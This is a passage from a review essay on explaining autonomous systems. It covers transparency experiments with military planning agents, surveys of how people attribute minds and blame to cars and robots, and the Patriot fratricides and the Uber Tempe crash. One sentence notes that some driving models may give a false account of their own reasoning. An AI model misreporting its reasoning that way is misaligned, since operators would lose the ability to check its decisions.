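2. Level 2 shows its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account.
3. Level 3 shows what it expects to happen, how likely the plan is to succeed and what is uncertain.

In an invented example, a commander wants a vehicle to inspect a bridge before a supply convoy gets there at 10:40. At level 1, the agent proposes sending ground vehicle B along the river road. It draws the route on a map as a dashed line and shows B's position and fuel.

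At level 2, the operator learns that vehicle A is closer but lacks the thermal camera needed in the fog, and that the agent chose the river road because it is the shortest route. The map can show part of this at a glance. Chen and colleagues describe a design in which larger icons mark vehicles that can arrive sooner and fainter icons mark less suitable ones, so A's icon would be large but faint.

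At level 3, she learns that B should arrive at 10:30 with half its fuel left, and that the agent can't predict how much the fog will slow B down.

Now a patrol tells her by radio that a fallen tree is blocking the river road, and the agent doesn't receive the message. With level 1 alone, she can't tell whether the agent already knows about the tree and has planned a way around it. Level 2 shows her that the agent considered only the length of the road, so she should reject the plan. If the patrol had instead reported that the convoy would arrive at 10:25, she would need level 3 to see that B would be too late.

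Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator short of time may need only levels 1 and 3. That would work for the early convoy but not for the tree. In *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for the Australian defence department, Bhaskara (2017) pointed out that nobody had tested this suggestion.

The model is meant to calibrate trust, so Chen and colleagues expect operators to trust an unreliable agent less when they can see its limits. But showing uncertainty is difficult because people misread probabilities. A rise from 0.95 to 0.99 looks small, although the odds of success go from 19:1 to 99:1. Chen and colleagues recommend ranges and graphics instead of single numbers. They also recommend giving military operators the chance of success rather than failure, because people take more risks when they think about avoiding losses. This advice seems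 better suited to a search than to an attack. Someone deciding whether to fire a weapon with a 95% chance of success should also see that one strike in twenty will go wrong.

### Accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones

The best-known test of the model is *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016). College students acted as operators of a team of uncrewed air, ground and surface vehicles on missions such as searching an area around a friendly boat. For each mission, an intelligent agent recommended one plan and offered a second as a backup. Every student completed eight missions with level 1 information, eight with levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three levels.

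The agent recommended the wrong plan in three of every eight missions, because it lacked information the student had, such as an intelligence report or a change in what the commander wanted. Bhaskara gives the acceptance and rejection rates for the two fuller displays and their gains over level 1. The remaining figures follow from these. The last column combines the two rates.

| Information shown | Accepted the agent's plan when it was right | Rejected it when it was wrong | Correct decisions per eight missions |
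|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 76% | 55% | 5.5 |
| Levels 1 and 2 | 87% | 67% | 6.4 |
| Levels 1, 2 and 3 | 89% | 81% | 6.9 |

A student who accepted every recommendation without reading it would have made five correct decisions out of eight. With level 1 alone, students did only slightly better. Reasons helped them accept good plans and reject bad ones. Adding level 3 did not significantly change how often they accepted good plans, but it helped them reject bad ones, perhaps because a note such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed" prompted them to check the plan against their own information.

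Students did not take significantly longer to decide with the fuller displays, and their workload did not increase. They trusted the agent's recommendations more when the display showed all three levels than when it showed only level 1, and their acceptance and rejection rates show that their trust was also better calibrated.

In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with a slightly different display and separated the agent's predictions from its uncertainty. Students again made the best decisions when they saw everything, including the uncertainty, and again reported no extra workload, but this time they took longer to decide. They rated this full display the least usable.

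### When more detail did not help

Julia Wright and colleagues got less encouraging results with RoboLeader, an agent that suggests route changes for a convoy of three vehicles. In *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias*, participants guided the convoy while watching for threats and answering messages from command. About a third of RoboLeader's suggestions were wrong. One group got only the suggestions. A second also got the reason for each, such as dense fog ahead. A third got the reason and the age of the report behind it, such as one hour.

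According to Bhaskara, people who got only the reason accepted fewer wrong suggestions than the other two groups, and rejected good suggestions about as often. Adding the age of the report cancelled the benefit. This is surprising, because Chen and colleagues had recommended warning operators when information such as a weather report was out of date. But an operator who knows that a report is an hour old still doesn't know what to do, since the fog may have cleared or thickened. Chen and colleagues describe a clearer method, marking each source green, yellow or red by reliability, but RoboLeader's messages did not use it.

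The group that got only the reason also reported the least trust in RoboLeader, although the differences were small. An army that chose the display with the highest reported trust in the agent might therefore have chosen one that led to worse decisions.

In a second experiment, participants could see information about both the original route and the suggested one. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of work with the model, reports that the effect of explanations now depended on the person. People who described themselves as prone to complacency did about as well as everyone else without explanations, but worse than the others with them. The explanations seemed to harm their performance more than they improved anyone's.

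Other experiments also suggest that people can be given too much information. Bhaskara describes one in which people guided a simulated team of soldiers and a robot to a destination while trying to save fuel and battery power. People who saw only the basic routes used the most fuel, and those who also saw the reasoning behind them used the least. Adding a chart that predicted how each choice would affect total consumption increased fuel use but made no difference to battery use. People who saw the reasoning, with or without the chart, also spent longer at each checkpoint.

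The 2018 review also covers an experiment with a simulated robotic mule that carries supplies for foot soldiers. Participants watched for threats while following the robot's progress on a display. The researchers paused the simulation and asked what the robot was doing, why, and what would happen next. Participants were better at answering why and what would happen next when the display included the robot's predictions as well as levels 1 and 2. The improvement on what would happen next is unsurprising, because the display showed the predictions. Both displays showed the robot's reasons, but seeing the expected result may have helped people understand why the robot had chosen the action. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further benefit, and none of the displays changed people's workload.

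Koen van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, includes a systematic review, written with Steven Mallam and Salman Nazir, of 17 controlled experiments. When people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it, transparency tended to improve their situation awareness and performance without adding to their workload. The results varied with the task, the type of agent and how well designers built the information into the main display.

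In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) also studied professionals instead of students, asking 34 ship's navigators to interpret information from a system that steers a vessel away from collisions and shallow water. According to the dissertation, transparency affected situation awareness and task performance in this setting, but not mental workload.

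Results from simple automation may not apply to agents that plan. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* describes three experiments on operating an industrial plant. Transparency improved performance in the first two, where automation controlled individual components, but not in the third, where automation carried out whole procedures and reported on them in a separate display. A system that plans an attack would be more like the automation in the third experiment.

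### Explanations in identifying targets

Most of these experiments involve routes and searches, but two come closer to deciding what to attack. In 2014 Tove Helldin and colleagues had people classify targets with the help of an automated classifier. The 2018 review reports that people classified more targets correctly when they could see how accurate the sensors were and how uncertain the classification was, but they also took longer and had a higher workload.

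In experiments that Mary Dzindolet and colleagues published in 2003, participants looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of wooded terrain, with help from an automated aid that sometimes made mistakes. Seeing mistakes lowered their trust, but less so if they had been told why the aid might go wrong. Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, cites this as evidence that such information helps people calibrate their trust. But Dzindolet and colleagues found that the explanation made people rely on the aid more even when the extra trust was unwarranted. An explanation such as "the aid sometimes mistakes shadows for people" gives people a reason to check the shadows, but it can also make every mistake seem excusable.

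### Whether explanations keep operators in control

Many governments and campaigners want humans to have "meaningful control" over weapons, which roughly means that a person decides on an attack with enough knowledge, time and power to be responsible for it. Explaining a system's recommendations seems to help, because an operator's approval is only a formality if they don't know the reasons for a recommendation.

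The experiment by Mercado and colleagues is good evidence for this. Students accepted 45% of the wrong plans with level 1 information and 19% with all three levels. But the students could compare the agent's reasons with their own intelligence reports. Suppose a targeting system recommends attacking a lorry because it "left a known launch site at 06:10". If the operator has separate drone footage of the site, she knows from the explanation what to look for. If she has only the explanation, she can judge whether it sounds plausible but not whether it is true, and the explanation for a mistaken recommendation may sound as plausible as any other.

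The RoboLeader results only partly support the concern that explanations can make people accept more wrong suggestions. In the first experiment, people given the longer explanation were about as likely to accept wrong suggestions as people given none. The stronger evidence comes from the people prone to complacency in the second experiment and from the search for camouflaged soldiers. These findings are reasons to test each display with recommendations that are wrong but well explained, and to reject it if operators approve more of them than they would without an explanation. They do not justify hiding an agent's reasoning from everyone.

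Operators also need to be able to act on what they learn. In an example from the 2018 review, an agent reports that its plan accounts for three constraints. The operator knows that one of them no longer matters and tells the agent to plan again without it. An operator who can only approve or cancel the plan has less control, even if she sees the same reasons. A crew with seconds to decide, like those whose Patriot missiles shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, might have no time to read the reasons.

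Operators are probably less careful in service than they were in these experiments. Mercado's agent was wrong in three of eight missions, so the students had good reason to stay alert. People are more likely to become complacent with a highly reliable system, and an operator who has approved 500 correct recommendations may barely read the next one. The explanations in Mercado's experiment were also always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong, so the experiment can't show what operators would do if an agent gave a false account of its reasoning, as some driving models may.

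Most of the participants were students with brief training, acting as operators. Lyons advises caution about short studies of novices, because people who know a robot well may see it and rely on it differently. Experienced operators might notice a weak reason that a student would miss, or they might have stopped looking for one. The students also weren't deciding whether to kill anyone. A mistake in a search task wastes time, and nobody can tell from such a task whether responsibility for an attack that could kill civilians would make operators more careful or more inclined to defer to the machine.

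Researchers usually did not check what operators had learned about the agent. Bhaskara notes that the studies she reviewed did not test whether transparency improved people's mental models. A student can reject a bad plan because the display shows that there is fog, and still be unable to predict what the agent will recommend on a clear day.

These researchers also paid little attention to whether the agent seemed human. They asked about trust, workload and usability, but the wording of their displays could easily have affected how much of a mind people saw in the agent. One message in the experiment by Stowers and colleagues, "The agent assumes that the man will be found quickly", describes a program as one would describe a colleague. "This estimate uses a short search time" would have given much the same information.

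In experiments published in 2024, Colin Holbrook and colleagues varied how human-like a robot looked and behaved. In a simulation, participants identified people as enemies or civilians and decided whether to kill them, and the robot then gave its opinion. When the robot disagreed, which it did at random, participants usually changed their minds, and their decisions became less accurate. They trusted the most human-like robot slightly more than the least human-like one. The researchers did not vary what the robot disclosed about its reasoning, so it remains unknown whether an explanation would have made people more willing to overrule it.

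## Questionnaire and interview studies of mind, purpose and blame

Most people who judge a self-driving car or an autonomous weapon after a death will never have used one. They will have read about it or watched a video, much like participants in online questionnaires, who judge machines from a few sentences or a short animation. Researchers can question hundreds of people this way and change one detail at a time. Such studies are good for finding out how people describe a machine's actions, how much of a mind they see in it and whom they blame, but less reliable for predicting how they would react as passengers.

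### Explaining a car by its purposes

People can explain a car's action by its purpose ("to let the pedestrians cross"), by its cause ("because pedestrians were waiting") or by what would have changed it ("without the pedestrians, it would have driven on"). *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compared these three types of explanation in two linked studies.

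In the first study, 54 people in the United States each watched seven short animations of traffic seen from above. In one, a blue car slows before a right turn because a building blocks its view, and then stops for pedestrians at a crossing. Participants described what the blue car did and then explained it in each of the three ways. Half read that the car was self-driving, and the others read only that it was a car. In the second study, 382 other people rated how satisfying, complete and detailed each explanation was, and how much it referred to the car's goals, desires or intentions.

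People often mentioned purposes without being asked. About 38% of the plain descriptions contained a phrase the researchers counted as expressing a purpose, such as "in order to". This count is generous, because the most common phrase was "wait to", which can equally describe a pause.

People rated explanations more highly the more they seemed to refer to the car's goals, and this predicted the ratings better than whether the explanations mentioned other road users, the road layout or traffic laws. But explanations written to answer the question about causes were rated as highly as those written to answer the question about purposes, and both were rated only slightly higher than those about what would have changed the action. Nearly three-quarters of the explanations mixed at least two types. So although people like to hear a purpose, they don't clearly prefer purposes to causes.

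Explanations of the self-driving car referred to goals about as much as explanations of the ordinary car (p = 0.4), and their quality ratings were about the same (p = 0.44). High p-values alone show only a failure to find a difference, but the researchers also calculated Bayes factors of 0.02, which means the ratings were about 50 times more probable if there was no difference than if there was one.

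However, only the people who wrote the explanations were told whether a human or a machine was driving. The people who rated them always answered questions about a "self-driving car". The result therefore shows that writers mention purposes as much when explaining a machine's driving as a human's, but not that readers find those purposes equally convincing for both.

The instructions also encouraged people to write about goals. The researchers told the writers where the blue car was going, and the question about purposes referred to the car's "goal". The car's planner stores a destination, which is a goal in an ordinary sense, and people can mention that goal without thinking that the car has a mind. Gyevnar and colleagues accept this, and compare such language to saying that a laptop won't talk to the printer.

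### What people expect a robot to say about itself

Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, asked 180 people in Britain what explanations they would expect from a household robot. Each person saw a picture of one of three robots: a one-armed Toyota machine, the small humanoid Nao, or Nadine, which looks much like a real woman. The participants then explained ten of the robot's actions, such as suggesting a nearby café.

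The researchers classed 64% of the explanations for the Toyota robot as anthropomorphic, 72% of those for Nao and 74% of those for Nadine. Human-like appearance had only a weak effect, and even the robot that looked least human got mostly anthropomorphic explanations.

These percentages depend heavily on what counts as anthropomorphic. Kopecka and Such counted an explanation as anthropomorphic if it implied that the robot could think, perceive, want, feel or choose. "The fridge was empty" counted because the robot must have perceived the fridge, and "To keep the plant healthy" counted because it implied a desire. An explanation that mentioned sensors or scanning did not count. Yet a person who says that the fridge was empty may have no view on whether the robot has a mind. Only four of the 1,800 answers mentioned feelings, and two mentioned a choice between alternatives.

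The participants also wrote what they expected to hear, which may differ from what would help them. For example, someone who expects a robot to talk like a person may learn more from a robot that doesn't.

### Purposes without wants

An explanation can tell people a machine's purpose without mentioning a want, so these findings don't necessarily support explanations in the language of wants and intentions, such as "I wanted to keep the children safe". "Slowing to keep to the school-hours speed limit" gives the purpose of Ana's car without suggesting that it cares about anyone.

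Purposes are worth including in explanations because, as Gyevnar and colleagues point out, a goal stays the same when circumstances change. If a road is closed, someone driving home will take another, and anyone who knows her goal can predict this. The stability of goals also makes a false purpose especially harmful, because it will mislead people in new situations too. A purpose should therefore come from the system that makes the decision, which is harder when that system is a trained network with no list of goals.

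Neither study tested whether purposes help people understand a machine. Omeiza's study of driving captions suggests caution, because people rated "why" captions highest but learned more from "why not" captions. Gyevnar and colleagues also cite experiments on simple programs, including one that judged whether people were over the drink-drive limit. People were more satisfied with explanations of what would have changed the program's answer than with explanations of what caused it, and the former also helped them predict what the program would do.

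It is also unclear whether describing a car's actions in terms of purposes makes it seem more human, because neither study measured this. Researchers could compare "slowing to keep to the limit", "I want to keep to the limit" and "speed limit: 30" by asking people what the car would do next and whether it has thoughts or feelings.

### How much of a mind people see

In a 2023 survey of American adults, one in five believed some AI systems were already sentient, meaning able to have good or bad experiences (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025, *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*). The survey asked about AI in general, but people may see much less of a mind in a car than in a chatbot.

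Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, compared particular machines. They showed 975 Americans short descriptions and pictures of 14 AI systems and 12 other things, including a rock, an ant, a chimpanzee and a corporation. Each person rated half of them from 0 to 100 on four qualities:

- **Agency** is the ability to make plans and exercise self-control.
- **Experience** is the ability to feel pleasure and pain.
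- **Moral agency** is the ability to do right or wrong.
- **Moral patiency** is the ability to be treated rightly or wrongly.

People thought that the AI systems could plan a little and feel almost nothing. Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy, had the highest average for agency, at 39, and a robotic puppy had the highest for experience, at 17. But a Tesla with the company's Full Self-Driving system averaged 55 for moral agency, about the same as a chimpanzee and far more than a robot vacuum cleaner (23). A corporation scored higher than any of the machines, and an adult human averaged 94.

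People considered the car surprisingly responsible, given that its description said it drives "with human supervision". The questions may be one reason. The researchers averaged answers about how wrong it would be for the thing to harm a person and how far it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. Someone who thinks it would be terrible for a car to hit a person could give a high answer to the first question without regarding the car as a moral being. A car can also kill people far more easily than a chatbot or a vacuum cleaner can.

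The AI systems that people thought had more agency or experience also tended to get higher ratings for moral agency, though the ratings did not match closely. Cicero was rated highest of the AI systems for agency but well below the car for moral agency. The researchers did not vary how much of a mind each machine seemed to have, so the ratings can't show that seeing a mind in a machine causes people to hold it responsible.

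*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that varied what people believed about a machine. In total, 2,702 people read about a fictional office assistant called Corion. The first experiment described Corion as either able or unable to act independently and set its own goals. The second described it as either having or lacking sensations and moods. The last two combined these descriptions.

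People who read that Corion was autonomous rated its ability to feel about 30 points higher on a 100-point scale than people who read that it was not, although neither description mentioned feelings. People who read that it had feelings rated its autonomy about 37 points higher. Across the four experiments, describing feelings did more to make people see a mind in Corion and care morally about AI, while describing autonomy did more to make AI seem threatening.

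A carmaker that advertises a car as making its own decisions may therefore lead some people to think that the car can feel. But the effect could come partly from the wording. The autonomous Corion "decided to change their goal" from doing sums to reading about wind and heat, which sounds like curiosity. A description of a car that changes lanes without asking might have a smaller effect.

The first two experiments also had no group that read a neutral description. People who read that Corion had no sensations or moods rated its ability to feel at only 6 out of 100, but without a neutral group, the researchers could not tell whether reading this made people see less of a mind in it. Telling people that a machine has no feelings would be a simple form of transparency, and could be used even for a neural network that nobody can explain.

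### Whom people judge more harshly

*Sacrifice One For the Good of Many* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) compared moral judgements of humans and robots in two online experiments with 316 people. In the scenario, a runaway train is about to kill four miners, and either a repairman or a repair robot can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. People expected the robot, more than the man, to divert the train, and they blamed the robot more than the man for doing nothing.

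Three further studies confirmed that people blame a robot more for doing nothing than for diverting the train, and a human more for diverting it (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2016, *Which robot am I thinking about*). Participants seemed to imagine a mechanical robot. When the researchers showed them one that looked more human, the difference in blame between robot and human shrank.

Scheutz and Malle hope to use such findings to set requirements for robots that can take or save lives, so that people find the robots' actions acceptable. The findings are useful for predicting public anger. But if people expect a robot to sacrifice one person to save four, that doesn't show that engineers should build it to do so. Likewise, the Moral Machine's results don't show whom a car should hit.

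Malle's later study *AI in the Sky* (2019), with Stuti Thapa Magar and Matthias Scheutz, described a decision about whether to launch a missile strike on a terrorist compound. Launching the missile would put a child's life at risk, and cancelling the strike would risk a terrorist attack. A human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI system made the decision. Only 72% of people were comfortable judging the AI system morally, and only 51% were comfortable judging the drone. Those who did judge the machines held them to the same standard as the pilot, and more than 80% thought the missile should be launched.

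However, people blamed the pilot more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, and this difference was larger for the pilot than for the machines. The researchers suggest that people see a pilot as part of a chain of command, which gives him a justification for launching that they don't readily extend to a machine. If so, how much people blame an autonomous weapon may depend on whether an explanation mentions who authorised the attack. The results exclude everyone who refused to judge the machine, about half the sample for the drone. Those people may think that only humans can be blamed for a strike, and their views on the commander would have been particularly interesting.

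In *Humans, machines, and double standards*, Mayer, Buchner and Bell (2023) asked people to judge road accidents in which a vehicle couldn't brake or swerve in time. It had to hit either an obstacle, which would kill the person inside, or one, two or five pedestrians. People read what the vehicle had done and rated the action from 1 ("very reprehensible") to 6 ("very justifiable"). In the first experiment, with 360 people, the average rating was 3.64 for a human driver's actions and 3.18 for an autonomous vehicle's.

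The second experiment, with 755 people, added a vehicle whose driving system was called Alina. After a short introduction, the descriptions used only this name. These were some of the average ratings:

| What the vehicle did | Human driver | Alina | Unnamed autonomous vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killed the person inside to save one pedestrian | 3.79 | 3.50 | 3.24 |
| Killed the person inside to save five pedestrians | 4.18 | 4.00 | 3.71 |
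| Killed one pedestrian to save the person inside | 3.12 | 2.84 | 2.62 |
| Killed five pedestrians to save the person inside | 2.47 | 2.08 | 1.91 |

Across all the scenes, the average rating was 3.39 for the human, 3.11 for Alina and 2.86 for the unnamed vehicle. Naming the vehicle therefore closed nearly half of the gap between it and the human. That is a surprisingly large effect for such a small change, although it is modest compared with how much people's ratings varied.

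The name's effect may have come from a difference in wording rather than from making the car seem human. Participants in the unnamed group read "autonomous vehicle" in every scene, whereas those in the Alina group got far fewer reminders that they were judging a machine. Mayer and colleagues didn't ask whether Alina seemed more human or had a mind, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

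People judged the human and both vehicles by similar principles, approving more of actions that saved more lives. The first experiment gave some evidence that the number of lives mattered more when people judged machines, but the larger second experiment did not confirm this. These results do not necessarily conflict with Malle's, because people in his studies judged a choice between acting and doing nothing, while the vehicle in these scenes had to drive into something either way.

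Mayer and colleagues suggest that people are more lenient with a human driver because they can easily imagine being in the driver's position. If that is right, a car's explanation of its rule would do little to win sympathy, because few people can imagine being a planning program.

### When people are easier on the machine

People sometimes judge human drivers more harshly than autonomous systems. In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* (2023), Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues asked 206 people in Britain about six traffic incidents involving either a human driver or an autonomous system. In five of them, people blamed the autonomous system more and trusted it less. In the sixth, which involved a bus, they blamed the human more. A follow-up experiment linked this reversal to whether people thought a human driver was more likely to have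 foreseen the accident.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that people blame a driver, human or machine, for failing at something they believe it can do. This would explain the harsher judgements in the other five incidents, because participants had read that the autonomous system was advanced and had "an impeccable safety record". A system with a worse record might have got less blame for the same accident.

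Zhang and colleagues want manufacturers to disclose their products' capabilities promptly because people may have wrong beliefs about what a car can do. Disclosure before a crash could change how people assign blame without making the car seem any more or less human. Suppose a company announces that its car can't reliably detect pedestrians in heavy rain, and the car then hits one in those conditions. People who know about this limit may blame the car less and ask why the company let it drive in the rain.

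The way a crash's cause is described also matters to how people assign blame. Zhang and colleagues discuss an experiment in which people blamed an automated system more than a human driver, but they point out that the system had "malfunctioned" while the human had been inattentive. People may have reacted to the kind of fault rather than to who was driving.

### Whether explanations move blame to the makers

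Some researchers hope that transparency will help people hold the right humans responsible. The reasoning has three steps:

1. An explanation makes a machine seem less human.
2. People blame a machine less when it seems less human.
3. The blame that they take off the machine goes to the people who made or used it.

The evidence for the first step is mixed. In the virtual-reality experiment, the car that explained its decisions seemed less human and much less conscious, but the experiments with the robot R5 gave inconsistent results.

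The second step is the weakest, because several experiments found the opposite. People judged Alina more leniently than the unnamed vehicle. They also blamed Iris, the talking car in the driving simulator, less than the same car without a name or voice. Mayer and colleagues cite further evidence that describing a car's decision in terms of thoughts and feelings may narrow the gap in blame between car and driver. If seeming human reduces the blame a car receives, an explanation that makes it seem less human should increase that blame.

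A simple formula shows how the first two steps combine:

effect on blame through human-likeness = a × b

An explanation's effect on blame through perceived human-likeness is a × b, where a is how much the explanation changes the machine's perceived human-likeness and b is how much blame changes for each additional point of human-likeness. In the virtual-reality experiment, a was about −0.6. If b were −0.5 (an invented number), each additional point of human-likeness would lower blame by half a point. The effect would then be −0.6 × −0.5 = 0.3, so the explanation would make people blame the car more. The explaining car got the most blame in that experiment, though not significantly more than the opaque one.

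The sign of b may also depend on what the machine did. People blame mechanical robots more than humans for doing nothing, but less for sacrificing someone. A robot that looks more human might therefore get less blame for doing nothing and more for sacrificing someone.

The comparison by Ladak and colleagues seems to support the second step, because machines with more of a mind tended to get higher ratings for moral agency. But being capable of wrongdoing is different from being blamed for a particular act. People generally hold adults more responsible than toddlers, but they also accept excuses from adults, such as having had no time to think. A machine that seems more human could likewise seem more responsible in principle but get more sympathy after an accident.

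People can fully blame both a car and its maker, or decide that a crash was nobody's fault, so blame isn't a fixed amount to be divided up, as the third step assumes. In Kim and Hinds's experiment, a robot's explanations reduced the blame on other people without reducing the blame on the robot, which is the opposite of what the third step requires. Ladak and colleagues warn that people who see a machine as a moral agent may let its developers escape responsibility, but they didn't ask how much people blamed the developers. Neither did Mayer and colleagues, who asked only about the vehicle or the driver.

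The content of an explanation can also shift blame directly, regardless of how human the car seems, and this effect could easily be larger than any effect the explanation has by changing how human the car seems.

To test the whole argument, researchers could describe the same crash to everyone while independently varying whether the car has a name and a voice and whether people learn why it crashed. Different groups should get explanations that point to the company, the pedestrian or neither. Participants should then rate the blame for the car, its owner, the manufacturer and the regulator on separate scales. If they had to divide 100 points between them, any blame taken off the car would automatically go to someone else, so the experiment couldn't test whether people really shift blame.

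### What developers think about delegated killing

Milford, Elger and Shaw (2025), in *‘That’s just weird’*, interviewed people who would receive this blame. In 2022 and 2023, they asked 46 experts on self-driving cars about cars that decide whom to kill when a crash is unavoidable. Thirty-three of the experts had worked directly on developing or testing self-driving cars, ten had related technical experience and three were regulators.

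Sixteen experts volunteered that a car's fatal decisions come from outside it. Most of them attributed these decisions to the car's designers or programmers, and some to its training data or surroundings. One compared the car to a lion, which can kill someone without being ethical or unethical. Because the interviews were open-ended, the 30 experts who didn't mention an outside source did not necessarily reject the idea.

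Among the experts who opposed letting cars make such decisions, six were worried about opacity. One said it would be very hard to find out who had "forced that decision", whether an ethics committee, a programmer or somebody else. This expert was worried about not knowing which people were involved, rather than not knowing how the software works. A record of who approved each version of the software might address that worry, but a log of the car's sensor readings would not.

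Other experts would accept the machine only if it was transparent. One would prefer a car to a human driver if people could follow why it had made its decision, which a good recorder could make possible. Another would prefer the machine if told beforehand how it would act, which a recorder could not show.

Some experts attribute a self-driving car's decisions to its programmers and also complain that nobody can trace those decisions. Milford and colleagues see this as a contradiction, but both claims can be true of a trained network. Its engineers choose the training data, run the tests and decide to release it, and they can be responsible for those choices even if they can't explain why the car turned left. This narrows Matthias's responsibility gap, though it doesn't settle whether the engineers could have foreseen a particular death.

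Some experts wanted a human to approve lethal decisions. One, comparing cars with military systems, said that a person must approve either the rule or the individual action. Nobody has time to approve the action when a car is about to crash, so a person can only approve the rule beforehand, and needs to know what it is to do so. A weapon's operator sometimes has time to approve each attack, but the experiments with military planning systems suggest that this protects people only if the operator can check the machine's output.

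The experts also disagreed about whether a machine's lack of emotion is a fault. Some thought that a decision to kill requires empathy or intuition, while others preferred a car's decision to a human reflex under stress. One expert pointed out that a rule programmed in advance involves intent, unlike a reflex. This could be another reason why explanations increase blame. A driver who swerves into someone in panic has half a second to decide, but a company may have had years to write a rule about whom to hit, and explaining the rule shows people that someone had time to think about it.

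Another expert suggested that bereaved families might accept a death more easily if a machine caused it, because there would be no "face to blame". The road-accident experiments offer little support for this, since people judged the autonomous vehicle more harshly than the human driver even when the outcome was identical. However, the participants were not bereaved relatives, and they were judging a diagram marked with a red skull.

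## What incidents and field observation show

After a fatal incident, investigators can often establish what the machine was doing, what the people in charge of it thought it was doing, and how long they had to notice the difference. In the best-documented cases, an explanation of the machine's decision would probably not have prevented the death. A simple warning, or honest information in advance about the machine's faults, would have been more likely to prevent it.

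### Patriot missiles in 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system whose software classifies objects on radar and can launch missiles at those it identifies as threats. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry, the Patriot crew saw a radar symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The software's criteria covered many types of these missiles from around the world, and were broad enough to fit an aircraft descending to land without answering the battery's electronic "friend or foe" signal. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. American investigators concluded that the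 crew had followed the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

A minute is long enough to read a short explanation, such as "descending fast, no reply to signal". That explanation would have been true, but it might have made the crew more confident that they were facing a missile. They needed to know how broad the criteria were and how rare real threats were. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 allied flights during the campaign and only nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. Patriot batteries shot down roughly one allied flight in 20,000, yet these two aircraft made up nearly a fifth of the American batteries' eleven engagements. The crew could not have worked out that proportion from the reasons for a single classification.

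A warning in the Tornado's cockpit might have done more. The inquiry concluded that the equipment that answers friend-or-foe signals had a fault, probably a power failure, and that the cockpit might not show such failures. The airmen could have followed procedures for returning without this equipment, but only if they knew it had failed. The senior officer who reviewed the inquiry recommended a cockpit warning for every type of failure. Even a warning might not have saved them, because the inquiry also found the instructions for flying without the equipment misleading.

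John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, describes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how the second aircraft, a US Navy F/A-18, was lost. After the Tornado's loss, units kept their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look before the system fired. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion level ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to intercept, its missile hit the F/A-18.

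The officer misunderstood what his order would do, because he either didn't know or didn't remember that the batteries were in automatic mode. A message such as "Automatic: launchers will fire when ready" could have corrected either mistake if he had seen it before giving the order. An explanation of the classification would probably have misled him, because it would have been based on the same interference that produced the false track.

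The operators' training had encouraged their excessive trust in Patriot. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that tests had repeatedly shown that the system could misclassify targets, but the training left this out and taught operators to react quickly and trust the system. A general who asked for Hawley's help also complained of operators' "lack of cognizance" of what was already on their screens, so showing them more information might not have helped.

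The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still happened in tests, especially when operators faced situations they hadn't trained for. He had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so he has an interest in being proved right. But the Defense Science Board also criticised the training and displays and recommended giving operators more control, although it noted that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

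The military took more than 20 months to release its report on the downed F/A-18 (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*). The pilot's father, who had flown in combat in Vietnam, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible and knew what the pressures of combat could do. His reaction fits the suggestion by Mayer and colleagues that people are more lenient when they can imagine themselves in the other person's position.

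### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board used the car's log to reconstruct how the software had classified Herzberg. The main steps, from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), were:

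| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
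| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; the software delays braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. She was walking across the road, but after most of these changes the software treated her as a new, stationary object.

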